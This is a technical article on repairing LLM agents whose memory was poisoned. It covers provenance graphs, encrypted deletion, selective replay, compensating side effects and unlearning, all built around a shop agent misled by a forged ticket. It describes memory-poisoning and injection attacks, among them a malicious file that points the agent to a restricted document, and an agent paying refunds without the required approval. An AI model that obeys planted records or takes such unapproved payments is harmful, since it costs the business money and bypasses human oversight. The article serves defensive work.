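Suppose the agent handled two tickets in Monday's session, the forged one and a request to leave parcels at a side door. By the end of the week, the model has written five texts:

| Text | What the model saw when it wrote the text | What shaped the text |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's refund note | Forged ticket, delivery request | Forged ticket |
| Monday's delivery note | Forged ticket, delivery request | Delivery request |
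| Tuesday's courier note | A message from the courier | The same message |
| Wednesday's note on the $120 refund | The customer's request, refund note | Both |
| Friday's summary | All four notes | All four notes |

If everything in the model's context counts as a parent, arrows lead from the forged ticket to both of Monday's notes, from the refund note to Wednesday's note, and from all three notes to the summary. The closure is then the ticket, these four texts and their embeddings, and only the courier note is outside it. If only the inputs in the last column count, the delivery note is outside it too. In both cases the closure includes the summary and extends beyond the store to the session transcripts and any training examples taken from them.

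### Which inputs count as parents

Ameur and colleagues call the first way of recording parents the sound rule. Under this rule, an item's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote the item: the new messages, the surrounding conversation and any memories the search returned. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, because the software only has to log what goes into the prompt.

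The attributed rule records only the inputs judged to have contributed. In the paper's experiments, these were the three inputs whose embeddings were closest to the new text. This rule removes far less, but it can miss a parent. If a summary covers nine notes about deliveries and one about refunds, the three closest notes may all be about deliveries. The summary is then left out of the refund note's closure, even though it contains the refund rule.

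In the experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing session summaries, the attributed rule left the topic of 13 of 71 forgotten secrets readable, while the sound rule left none. These experiments tested secrecy, and knowing that Alice has a new door code is much less harmful than knowing the code. With a bad lesson, the topic alone can be enough for the agent to repeat the mistake, as when a summary mentions "small refunds without approval".

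The sound rule comes with a proof, which the paper calls the context-confinement lemma. It treats the model as a function that computes a text from its context, its weights and some randomness. The lemma states that the content of a source *s* has no effect on any item outside the closure of *s*. The proof goes through the items outside the closure in the order the system created them:

1. If the item is itself a source, it doesn't depend on *s*, because the lemma assumes that sources are independent of each other.
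2. If the model wrote the item, none of its parents is in the closure, because any item with a parent in the closure is in the closure too.
3. Under the sound rule, these parents make up the whole context. They are all older than the item, so the proof has already shown that none of them depends on *s*.
4. The model therefore computed the item from a context, weights and randomness that don't depend on *s*, so the item doesn't depend on *s* either.

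The attributed rule breaks the third step, because the context may contain something that the rule didn't record.

Ameur and colleagues name three limits that no storage scheme can overcome. The weights may already hold the information, another source may repeat it, or someone may have copied it out of the system before the removal. As an example of the first limit, the shop's fine-tuned model might write the refund rule into a new note because of its training, even with nothing in its context to suggest it.

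The proof also assumes that the bad record didn't change which items the model saw. Suppose the forged notice led the store to mark the real approval policy as outdated. A week later, with neither the notice nor the policy in its context, the agent writes a note saying "no approval rule on file". No arrow leads from the ticket to this note, yet the agent wouldn't have written it if the ticket had never arrived. To catch such cases, the system would also have to record what each source replaced or removed.

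### How much good memory a removal destroys

The sound rule removes many items that contain nothing bad, such as the delivery note. How much is lost this way depends mainly on fan-in, the number of sources behind an item. Fan-in includes both the sources the model saw directly and those that reached it through older memories.

Suppose a removal deletes each source independently with probability *p*, and an item survives only if all its sources do. An item with fan-in *f* then survives with probability (1 − *p*)ᶠ. At *p* = 1%, about 3.9% of items with four sources are lost (1 − 0.99⁴), as are about 63% of items with 100 sources.

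Ameur and colleagues tested this on long conversations between two people, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the memories. They varied how much of the conversation the model saw at once:

| What the model saw | Average fan-in | Memories lost when 1% of turns go | Predicted loss | Answer score before any removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 23.5 |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 24.1 |
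| 8 turns | 7.0 | 7.0% | 6.8% | 20.7 |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 18.2 |
| A whole session and earlier summaries | 126.2 | 64.4% | 67.3% | 12.9 |

The answer score measures how much the words in the model's answers overlap with those in the correct answers. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten conversations, removing 1% of turns also removed 73.0% of the memories when the model wrote them from whole sessions, and 3.8% when it wrote them from four-turn windows. The prediction for whole sessions was 77.2%, calculated by averaging the formula's results over the actual fan-ins. Using the mean fan-in of 181.5 instead would overstate the loss at 84%.

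The shop has only one forged ticket to remove, but many memories can derive from a single source. In the five-conversation test, where each conversation had roughly 190 memories, removing one turn erased 58 of them on average under the sound rule and 2.5 under the attributed rule. Much of this difference arises because the system shows the model old summaries when it writes a new one, and the new summary inherits all their sources.

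Existing products can have the same problem. mem0, for example, gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. When the researchers removed two messages from a six-message conversation, only 1 of the 11 memories remained.

The first of the paper's two remedies is re-derivation, in which the model writes the lost memories again from the sources and memories that survived. With the 7-billion-parameter model, removing 1% of turns cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Re-deriving the memories of 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and brought the score back to 27.9. Removing 10% of turns left no memories and a score of 2.0, which re-derivation raised to 27.3. These scores cover only questions whose evidence survived the removal.

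In the shop, re-derivation would bring back the delivery note and a clean summary of the week. But re-derivation needs the original messages, so it won't work for a memory store that keeps only extracted facts.

The second remedy is to write memories from small windows of a few turns, without showing the model earlier summaries. In the larger test, this also gave better answers than writing from whole sessions, scoring 31.8 before any turns were removed and 30.7 after 1% were removed. However, the questions were about what two people had said to each other. An agent that learns from experience also needs lessons such as "customers who mention the warranty usually want a replacement", which it can only draw from many cases. Small windows would rule out such lessons, so the shop would have to rely on re-derivation for those.

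### How Linera makes a closure unreadable

Linera encrypts every item with its own key, and the keys follow the arrows of the graph. Each item has a random tag, from which the system can compute a secret number. For a source, this number is the key. For an item the model wrote, Linera computes the key by hashing the keys of all its parents together with the item's own number:

key(*d*) = hash(key(*p*₁), …, key(*p*ₘ), number(*d*))

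To open Friday's summary, the system needs the refund note's key, and to compute that key it needs the forged ticket's key. Once it can no longer compute the ticket's key, it can't open the ticket or anything derived from it, even items it hasn't found.

Linera still has to make one number unrecoverable while keeping the others, so it computes the numbers from a tree of hashes. The root is a secret value. Hashing it with 0 or 1 gives the values of the two branches below, and repeating this for each branch eventually gives the leaves, which are the numbers. If tags had only two binary digits, the tree would have four leaves (00, 01, 10 and 11). To remove leaf 01, the system saves the value of leaf 00 and the value of the branch above 10 and 11, then erases the root, the branch above 00 and 01, and leaf 01. It can still compute the other three leaves, but nobody can run the hash backwards to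 recover 01. Linera's tags have 32 digits, so each removal adds at most 32 saved values.

Each text the model wrote also has a number, so the engineer can remove that text without removing its sources. If the agent drew a wrong conclusion from honest messages, she can remove the conclusion and whatever the agent built on it, and the messages stay readable.

Because the keys follow the arrows, they also protect the copies that the model makes. When the system in the earlier test destroyed only the source's own key, the attacker still recovered 67 of 71 secrets because of these copies. In 60 cases, another memory contained the exact secret in readable form.

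These results are about secrecy, but making an item unreadable also stops it from influencing the agent through the store, because the harness can't put a text into the context if it can't decrypt it. Linera encrypts the embeddings too, in small groups, and rebuilds each affected group without the removed items, so they no longer affect which records a search returns.

Linera doesn't remove text already in the context of an open session or change the weights. It also misses items if a tool reads the memory without going through the software that records parents. Its removal is permanent, but for a bad lesson it is usually enough to exclude the closure from every search, which the engineer can undo.

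### Following the graph in DeLLM

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model and numbers and stores every message. When a new message arrives, DeLLM finds up to five similar earlier messages and sends only those to the model with the new one. It then records a link from each of these messages to the model's reply. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the links from it and either removes everything it reaches or marks that material as unavailable for future contexts.

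In the Paris example, the user states their city in message 1. DeLLM included this message in the context for replies 2, 4 and 8, but not for reply 6, so deleting message 1 removes replies 2, 4 and 8 and keeps the rest. If DeLLM also sent the previous exchange with each new message, as an ordinary chatbot does, every reply would depend on the one before it, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it.

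Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. With GPT-4.1 nano as the model, deleting a fact reduced accuracy on questions about it from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% of a model with no memory. Accuracy on other facts stayed at 100%. When the same model had the full conversation in its context and the user asked it to delete the fact, it still answered 96% of the questions correctly. The test measures secrecy, meaning whether the model can still state the fact.

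Searching for similar text did much worse than using the graph. For 20 of these people, the researcher deleted every message whose similarity to the deletion request exceeded a threshold. To match DeLLM's result on the deleted facts, she had to set the threshold so low that only 25.8% of the answers about the other facts were still correct.

DeLLM keeps its closures small by giving the model only a few messages, which lowers accuracy somewhat. On one set of long conversations, it answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for the same model with everything in its context. It also can't link one user message to another. For example, it draws no arrow between "I live in Paris" and a later message from the same user, "I usually run next to the Seine".

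A stricter test of removal compares the agent with one that never received the item, as the definition of retraction requires. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs. One agent received a made-up secret, wrote a summary and then deleted the original message, while the other went through the same steps without the secret. When asked a single question, the first agent revealed the secret in 68% of 200 cases and the second in none. When the system also removed or rebuilt every summary that had the deleted message as a source, neither agent revealed the secret.

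The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers' software wrote the summaries by copying the messages and recorded every parent. More surprisingly, when they stored three parts of a secret in separate records, with a public rule for joining them, three models reconstructed the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, a shop could store "under $500 counts as a small refund" in one note and "small refunds need no approval" in another. An agent that retrieves both can combine them into the forger's rule, even though neither note contains it.

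### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

Re-deriving a large closure takes time, and the agent may go on using bad items in the meantime. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a procedure that takes the whole closure out of service before any repair begins. It handles three events: someone deletes a source, corrects it, or changes a tool so that stored procedures no longer work. The procedure then runs as follows:

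1. Follow the arrows from the affected source and withdraw everything they reach.
2. For each withdrawn item, check whether the remaining sources are enough to rebuild it. If they aren't, it stays out.
3. Choose which of the other items are worth the cost of rebuilding.
4. Rebuild them in order, parents before children.
5. Test each new version and return it to service only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

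In the third step, the system chooses which withdrawn items to rebuild, and an item may be worth rebuilding only because another item needs it. Each item *i* has a value *w*ᵢ and takes effort *c*ᵢ to repair. The system picks the set of items with the largest total of *w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ, where λ sets how much effort matters. The set must include every withdrawn item that a chosen item needs. Suppose λ = 1, the weekly summary has a value of 6 and takes 2 units of effort, and the delivery note it needs has a value of 1 and takes 3. Rebuilding the note alone loses 2, but it makes the summary possible, which gains 4, so rebuilding both gains 2. Zhao and colleagues show that minimum cut, a standard network algorithm, finds the best set exactly.

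MemoRepair tested its procedure on records of agents using tools (ToolBench) and working through long tasks (MemoryArena). With six existing memory systems, between 70% and 94% of the affected items stayed in service after a source changed. With MemoRepair, none did. MemoRepair's result follows from the first step as long as the graph is complete, so it isn't an independent finding.

The more informative question is how much the agent gets back. The table shows the share of potentially repairable items that returned to service:

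| Event | ToolBench, MemoRepair | ToolBench, repairing everything possible | MemoryArena, MemoRepair | MemoryArena, repairing everything possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| Changed tool | 36.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

MemoRepair restored over 90% as many items as the exhaustive repair while using 57% to 76% of the resources. But even the exhaustive repair restored only a small share of items after a deletion, because many can't be rebuilt without the deleted source. A correction gives the system a source to rebuild from, so the shop should enter the real approval policy as a correction to the forged notice instead of only deleting the notice.

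Some systems avoid withdrawing sound items in the first place. *Stashbird* (2026) records which conversations support each stored relation. When someone deletes a conversation, the system removes only the relations that no remaining conversation supports. This is close to Doyle's rule that a belief survives if one of its justifications still holds. The system also keeps affected summaries out of searches until the model has rewritten them.

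*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check before re-running actions that relied on a bad memory. One sound source is enough to keep an item, even if that source supports only part of it. A plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives if a good source supports just the destination. In the shop example, Friday's summary would survive because of the courier note, with the refund rule still in it. Checks of this kind work better on single claims than on whole summaries.

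There is little evidence so far that following the graph improves what an agent later says or does. *PACMI* (2026) marks facts as invalid when the facts they depend on change. This step put the dependent facts into the right state, but on its own it made no statistically significant difference to the final answers. The system as a whole gave more correct answers than its strongest competitor. The test used small memory stores, so the step may have a larger effect in stores with longer chains of dependent items.

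### When arrows are missing

All these methods depend on a complete graph. Zhao and colleagues deleted a random share of the arrows and measured how many of the affected items stayed in service. With 1% of the arrows missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. These figures are close to 1 − 0.99¹⁹ and 1 − 0.95¹⁹, the shares that would be missed if each item could be reached only through a chain of 19 arrows.

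The shop's agent saved its refund note without a ticket number, so no arrow leads from the forged ticket to the note, and the recorded closure contains only the ticket. Chen and colleagues point out that the wording of a retrieved memory can't restore provenance that the system discarded when it wrote the memory, so reading the note more closely doesn't help.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a behavioural test of a filter that blocked memories from untrusted sources. The filter failed when it ran after summarization, because the summaries no longer showed where their content came from. The immediate results can also look harmless. In one setting, the attack succeeded in only 8.3% of cases, but in 99.0% the summary made outside content seem more authoritative.

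The system also has to keep track of where a claim first came from each time the claim is passed on. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests a memory that gives less weight to claims from the open web. An attacker's false claim that a project had moved to a different database never changed the agent's answer when it came straight from the web, but it changed the answer every time when a trusted tool had picked it up and passed it on. The attack failed again when the claim kept its original low rating. However, this protection also made the agent ignore a true correction that came from the web.

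If the shop kept the full text of every prompt, the engineer can still build the graph afterwards, since each prompt shows what the model saw. Ameur and colleagues compared their rules this way, replaying one log of prompts under each.

Without the prompts, she can use dates. Nothing the agent wrote before Monday's ticket can have come from it, but she has to treat everything the agent wrote afterwards as suspect. If the original messages still exist, the model can use them to rewrite the suspect memories, leaving out the ticket. This may mean redoing most of a month's work.

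Searching for similar text is quicker but unreliable. Ohrimenko tried it on conversations that came without a graph. The model could still answer 40% of the questions about removed messages at a similarity threshold of 0.8 and 18% at 0.4, while a model with no memory could answer 13%. On the invented people, it could still answer about 80% and 50% at the same thresholds, so a threshold that works for one store may fail in another.

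If the original messages are gone too, the engineer can only edit the summary by hand. She can delete "Small refunds: approve directly", but the summary may also include the claim that customers are happiest when refunds arrive the same day. The agent may have learned this from the refunds it paid without approval or from an ordinary week of tickets, and she can't tell which from what is left in the store.

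## Repairing an agent that has already acted on a bad record

Deleting the refund note and rewriting Friday's summary cleans the memory store, but the agent has already used the note to plan and pay Wednesday's $120 refund. Those steps are still in the session and its log, where the agent can copy them.

Deleting a bad record also doesn't give the agent the information it would have had without that record. In one of the test cases by Wang and colleagues, a user asks which shop has the lowest price for a product. A poisoned record listed one shop's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another shop at $66.95. Removing the record didn't bring back the true price, and the agent gave the right answer only after it ran its price comparison again. In another case, three poisoned records repeated the same wrong name for a button. One repair method deleted all three, but the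 agent still gave the wrong name.

Errors can also spread through the skills an agent writes for itself. Lin and colleagues cite a study of an agent that distilled new skills from its earlier work over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all.

### Restoring a snapshot or replaying the work

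A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole memory store. The engineer can restore one from before the ticket, replay the later work on top of it, or replay only the steps that depended on the ticket:

| Repair | Good work lost | Cost | What may remain in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot | Everything the agent stored afterwards | Almost no computation | Nothing from the ticket |
| Restore it and replay all later steps without the ticket | Little, if the original inputs still exist | Every later step | Only what later inputs repeat |
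| Replay only the dependent steps | Little | Only those steps | Whatever the dependency records miss |

None of these repairs changes the weights. If the shop has already fine-tuned the model on the month's refunds, the engineer should replay with the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) builds the snapshot approach into Google's open-source agent framework. It saves the whole store at every write, and a rollback discards all versions after the chosen one. Undoing Monday's ticket on Friday would therefore also erase Tuesday's courier note. Google's Vertex AI service keeps a separate history for each memory, so undoing the ticket there would keep the courier note but leave the refund rule in the summary.

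ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "go back to when this was true", and looks for the matching version. It picked the right one for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another, although the paper's text gives 39.4% for the second. A version that is too recent may still contain the bad record, and restoring one that is too old loses more of the agent's good work than necessary. An engineer who knows when the ticket arrived can avoid the search by giving the version's number.

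The team then tested whether the agent answered questions as if the later information had never arrived. With Llama-3.1-8B on the first benchmark, the answer score was 36.1% after a rollback, 28.9% when the system only retrieved relevant records, and 19.3% when the model saw the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part. The rollback score is still low, probably in part because the system often restored the wrong version.

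Repairs often damage good memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. Where the attack had succeeded, repair removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%, and it did both in 56.1%.

### Uyar's selective revocation and replay

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, 2026) compares deletion, rollback and selective replay on the same attacks. An agent works with local files over four sessions. In the first it reads a malicious file and saves notes, and in the second it does ordinary work. After the repair, the third session tests whether the attack still works, and the fourth tests whether the agent can answer a question that needs a harmless fact from earlier.

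Uyar's method first withdraws every stored item derived from the malicious source. It then re-runs only the steps that wrote memories from bad inputs, using clean inputs instead. If it can't clean a step's inputs, it returns to a checkpoint of the store and replays everything after that point.

The main tests covered eight tasks and two kinds of memory: separate notes, and one summary that the agent keeps rewriting. The results for openly worded attacks were:

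| Repair | Attack still works | Harmless facts answered correctly | Model calls with separate notes | Model calls with a rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Clear all memory | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdraw derived items without replay | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay everything after it | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
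| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The agent made 8 calls even without a repair, so selective replay of separate notes seems to have added only one call, compared with nine for full replay. With a rolling summary, selective replay saved no calls because the system fell back to full replay every time. The unrepaired agent scored 0% on harmless facts although it had lost no memories, so a low score can reflect misbehaviour as well as forgetting.

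These tests used a rule-based program in place of a language model. Uyar also ran two of the tasks with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, three times each. The attack worked in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with selective replay. In one task, the malicious file contained an instruction to consult a restricted document for questions about reimbursement. The repair withdrew four stored items and re-ran two writing steps, and the agent went back to using the public travel policy. It still remembered that contractors could claim $45 a day for meals.

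Uyar assumes that the engineer already knows which sources are suspicious. The argument that the method is sound requires the engineer's list to include every compromised source, though it may include innocent ones too. If the forger had filed two tickets and the engineer listed only one, the notes from the other would stay in use. The argument also requires complete provenance for the stored items.

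### Dependency-guided rollback repair

Wang and colleagues also start from known faulty memories, but their method repairs the agent's claims, plans and tool calls as well as its memory store. Zhao and colleagues' MemoRepair rebuilds only stored items. Both draw on older ideas from computing. Database recovery uses a log to undo operations after a failure, and program slicing finds the parts of a program that affect a given value.

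The method has five stages:

1. **Build the graph.** The nodes are user messages, memory records and the steps of the session, such as claims, plans, tool calls, tool results and answers. Typed arrows record how they are related. A "support" arrow runs from a memory to a claim that uses it, a "produce" arrow runs from a step to the memory it writes, and "chain" arrows record the order of steps. The harness has to log these relations during the session, because the method doesn't infer them from the text.
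2. **Trace from the fault.** The software starts at the step that wrote the faulty memory, or at the memory itself if the log contains no such step. It collects everything it can reach without using chain arrows, since coming later is no evidence of influence.
3. **Check for independent support.** The software keeps a claim, plan, answer or memory change that it reached if at least one direct source is sound. It traces derived memories back to their original sources in a similar way.
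4. **Plan the repair.** The software deletes the faulty memories and marks unsupported steps as invalid. Of those steps, it schedules the ones that could have affected the final answer, and here it does follow chain arrows. It also schedules the step that wrote the faulty memory, even if that step passed the support check.
5. **Replay.** The agent redoes the scheduled steps in their original order, using the repaired store. It repeats invalid tool calls if it still needs them, and always writes a new final answer.

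If *F* is the set of faulty memories, *A*₀ everything reached in the second stage and *U* the user's messages, the rule for keeping a step *v* in the third stage is:

keep *v* if some direct source *p* of *v* is outside *F* ∪ *A*₀ ∪ *U*

The rule excludes user messages because a request can prompt a step without confirming that the step is right. It also excludes everything in *A*₀ to avoid circular support, which Doyle's system also had to prevent.

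One customer-support case illustrates the stages. While updating a summary, the agent had changed a refund window from 30 days to 45. Tracing forward from that update, the software reached 21 items. It deleted the wrong summary, had the agent redo the update and the affected part of the answer, and kept four later memories that had other support. The new summary and answer both gave 30 days.

### How one good source can save a bad plan

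Suppose that on Wednesday the shop's agent planned to refund $120 for a lost parcel without asking a manager. It based the plan on three sources:

| Part of the plan | Source | After the engineer deletes the refund note |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is lost | The courier's tracking result | Supported |
| The refund is $120 | The order record | Supported |
| The agent can pay without asking a manager | The refund note | Unsupported |

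The check passes the whole plan because the tracking result is sound. It then accepts the payment call and its result because it accepted the plan, so an unapproved payment stays in the session as valid earlier work. A stricter check would require a source for each part of the plan. It would reject the last part, and the agent would have to plan the refund again under the real policy.

In the team's main benchmark, 141 of the 143 derived memories examined passed the check, and the software took none out of service. It removes a memory only if the memory fails the check and also contains a number, identifier, date or status word that appears in a faulty memory and in no clean one. Friday's line "Small refunds: approve directly" contains no number, identifier or date, so it could stay in service even without any support.

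When the team switched off the check and treated every affected item as unsupported, the share of correct answers after repair rose from 85.3% to 88.0%. But the agent kept 98.6% of its good memories instead of all of them, and the average repair took 6.5 model calls instead of 5.7. The shop would probably accept the lost memories and extra calls, since one wrong refund can cost more than several model calls.

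A stricter check still can't separate good from bad content inside a single record. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 planted records. Some placed a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed these instructions without destroying the true content, so the *memorywire* recovery tool sets these records aside for a person to review.

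### Immediate recovery and recurrence

Wang and colleagues built 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted four kinds of faults: poisoned records, outdated records, records about another user, and summaries that had drifted from their sources. They kept only cases in which the fault changed the agent's answer. Each repair method received the identifiers of the faulty memories.

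A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. For each recovered case, the researchers then loaded the repaired store into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. If this answer was wrong, the fault had recurred. Both measures concern behaviour. The last column of the table combines them into the share of all 150 cases in which the answer was right both times. All figures are for GPT-4o, an older model:

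| Repair | Recovered | Recurred among recovered cases | Good memories kept | Model calls | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Trace and replay the session, leave the store alone | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 4.7 | 40% |
| Have a model propose the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
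| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
| The same, but replay nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Dependency-guided repair recovered more cases than the strongest competitor, in which a language model reads the failed session and proposes what to delete and replay. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls. But its repairs failed more often when the agent used the store again for a second request, so it did slightly worse over both requests together. Replaying nearly all the steps gave the most lasting results, at about four times the cost.

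Outdated records accounted for 25 of the 34 recurrences, while none of the 34 recovered cases with a poisoned record failed again. This may be partly because repairing an outdated record requires both deleting the old fact and storing the new one. If the repair only deletes the old fact, the next answer still lacks the new one, and the test counts that as a recurrence.

The results also depended on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, the fault recurred in 9.1% of cases after dependency-guided repair and in 10.8% after model-proposed repair. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. Each test ran only once, so the higher recurrence with GPT-4o isn't strong evidence against selective replay in general.

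A second benchmark used 50 cases adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a test of long-term memory. All the faults were poisoned records, and 45 cases had more than one. Dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0% of cases, and the fault recurred in 5.9% of those. The next best method, which traced the session but did not change the memory store, recovered 54.0%, with recurrence in 3.7% of those. The low recurrence fits the pattern for poisoned records in the first benchmark.

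For an urgent answer, selective replay is a reasonable first choice. If the agent will keep using the store, the engineer should then check the repair by repeating the original request in a fresh session, and replay everything if the result is wrong. In the GPT-4o tests, 56 of the 150 cases would have needed the full replay. The average would have been about 15 model calls per case, plus the checks, compared with 24 for replaying nearly everything from the start. This only works if the engineer can recognise a wrong result, which is harder with a slightly biased product recommendation than with an unapproved refund.

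### Payments and messages outside the agent

Replay can do more harm if it sends a payment twice. Yao and colleagues avoid this by simulating tool calls with outside effects during replay and matching them to the original calls by ID. Wang and colleagues require that the engineer can reset each tool, call it twice without a second effect, or compensate for its effects. Neither approach recovers the money the shop already paid. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which software can roll back, from external effects, which it must delay, audit or compensate for.

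Compensation means taking a new action to counter an old one. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. Engineers split a long job into small transactions and give each one a compensating operation. If a trip fails after the agent has booked a flight and then a hotel, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that one such system, SagaLLM, relies on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, and the model may make them up. In the shop, an invented order number could lead the agent to charge the wrong customer.

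Before compensating anything, the shop needs a list of the affected refunds. Ding and colleagues recommend linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record leads to a limited list. Without such links, staff would have to check every unapproved refund since Monday. Each effect then needs its own decision:

| Effect | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
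| $480 paid to the forger | Ask the payment provider to reverse it | The loss, if the provider refuses or the money is gone |
| $120 paid for a lost parcel | Have a manager review the refund | Nothing, if the customer was entitled to it |
| An email explaining the false refund rule | Send a correction | Whatever the customer did after reading the first email |

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight ways an agent's effects on outside systems can go wrong. Several arise when a payment call times out and the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it tries to reverse a payment that never happened, it creates a new error. The agent should first check the outcome with the payment system, or use an ID that makes a repeated call harmless.

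Other effects remain even if the compensation works. In one of their examples, a supplier acts on an offer before the company withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't reverse what the supplier has done.

Agents often lack the information they need to compensate safely. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The protocol's standard labels can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight problems, such as a way to confirm an outcome or reverse an effect. An engineer who controls the connection to a tool can add this information, but has to do it separately for each tool.

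Sorting actions before the agent takes them is safer. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes actions that software can undo, actions with a limited loss that someone can reimburse, and actions such as irreversible transfers, which the agent shouldn't take without approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for. The shop could also hold each refund for a day, but that would have saved the $480 only if someone had recognised the forgery by Tuesday.

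## Unlearning a bad lesson from weights

The shop has cleaned its memory store and reviewed the refunds, but its agent still pays small refunds without asking a manager, a habit it learned in the month-end fine-tuning. Retraining without the bad transcripts would remove their influence, but it would take another training run. Unlearning is meant to get the same result with less computation by changing the trained weights. Most methods for large models are approximate, so they aren't guaranteed to reach the weights that retraining would produce.

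### Why there is no record to delete

Training adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch. In the simplest version, example *z*ₜ changes the weights θₜ like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(*z*ₜ, θₜ)

Here ∇*L* is again the gradient of the loss, and η sets the size of the step. Each step changes many weights, and other examples change the same weights. A weight that makes an unapproved payment more likely may also help the agent fill in the order number correctly.

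Even if the engineer had saved every update, she couldn't retract a transcript by subtracting its updates, because each gradient depends on weights that earlier examples had already changed. A model with a single weight shows the problem. Let the loss on an example with value *z* be ½(θ − *z*)² and let η be 0.5, so that each step moves θ halfway towards *z*. The model starts at 0, then sees a bad example with value 8 and two good ones with value 2:

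| After | Weight with the bad example | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Bad example | 4 | 0 |
| First good example | 3 | 1 |
| Second good example | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The bad example raised the weight by 4, but the good examples then reduced its influence to 1, so subtracting 4 from the final value gives −1.5 instead of 1.5. In a large network, later training can shrink a bad example's influence, as it does here, or build on it, and no short formula gives the result.

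### Making the bad examples less likely

Unlearning methods usually start from a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence the engineer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose effect should stay. The shop's forget set is the transcripts with unapproved refunds. Let *L*f and *L*r be the average losses on the two sets, *p*θ the probability that the model gives output *y* after context *x*, and *p*₀ the same probability before unlearning. The main methods train the model to minimise these quantities:

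| Method | Quantity to minimise | Effect on the shop's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −*L*f | Unapproved payments become less likely, with no limit on the push |
| Gradient difference | −*L*f + α*L*r | The same, while the model also trains on good transcripts |
| Negative preference optimization | Average of (2/β) log(1 + (*p*θ/*p*₀)^β) over the forget set | Unapproved payments become less likely, with a push that fades |
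| Training on corrected examples | Average of −log *p*θ(*y*′ \| *x*), where *y*′ is the right action | Requests for approval become more likely |

Gradient ascent runs fine-tuning backwards, raising the loss −log *p* on the bad output. Because this loss has no upper limit, training can keep raising it long after the bad output has disappeared, and can ruin the rest of the model. Gradient difference counters this damage by training on the retain set at the same time. A larger α, the weight on the retain loss, protects more of the model's other abilities but weakens the unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses gradient difference as one of its main methods.

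Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the push itself. For each bad example, the push is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

*w* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*θ/*p*₀

At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. With β = 1, *w* drops to about 0.18 once the bad output is ten times less likely.

Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of one output without controlling which others take its place. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, derive this from the gradient. If a model assigns a score to each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities, a step of gradient ascent lowers the bad answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. It raises every other score in proportion to that answer's own probability. Suppose the shop's model chooses among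 three actions, and the engineer takes one step with η = 1:

| Action | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without approval | 70% | −0.3 | 59% |
| Refuse the refund | 20% | +0.2 | 28% |
| Ask for approval | 10% | +0.1 | 13% |

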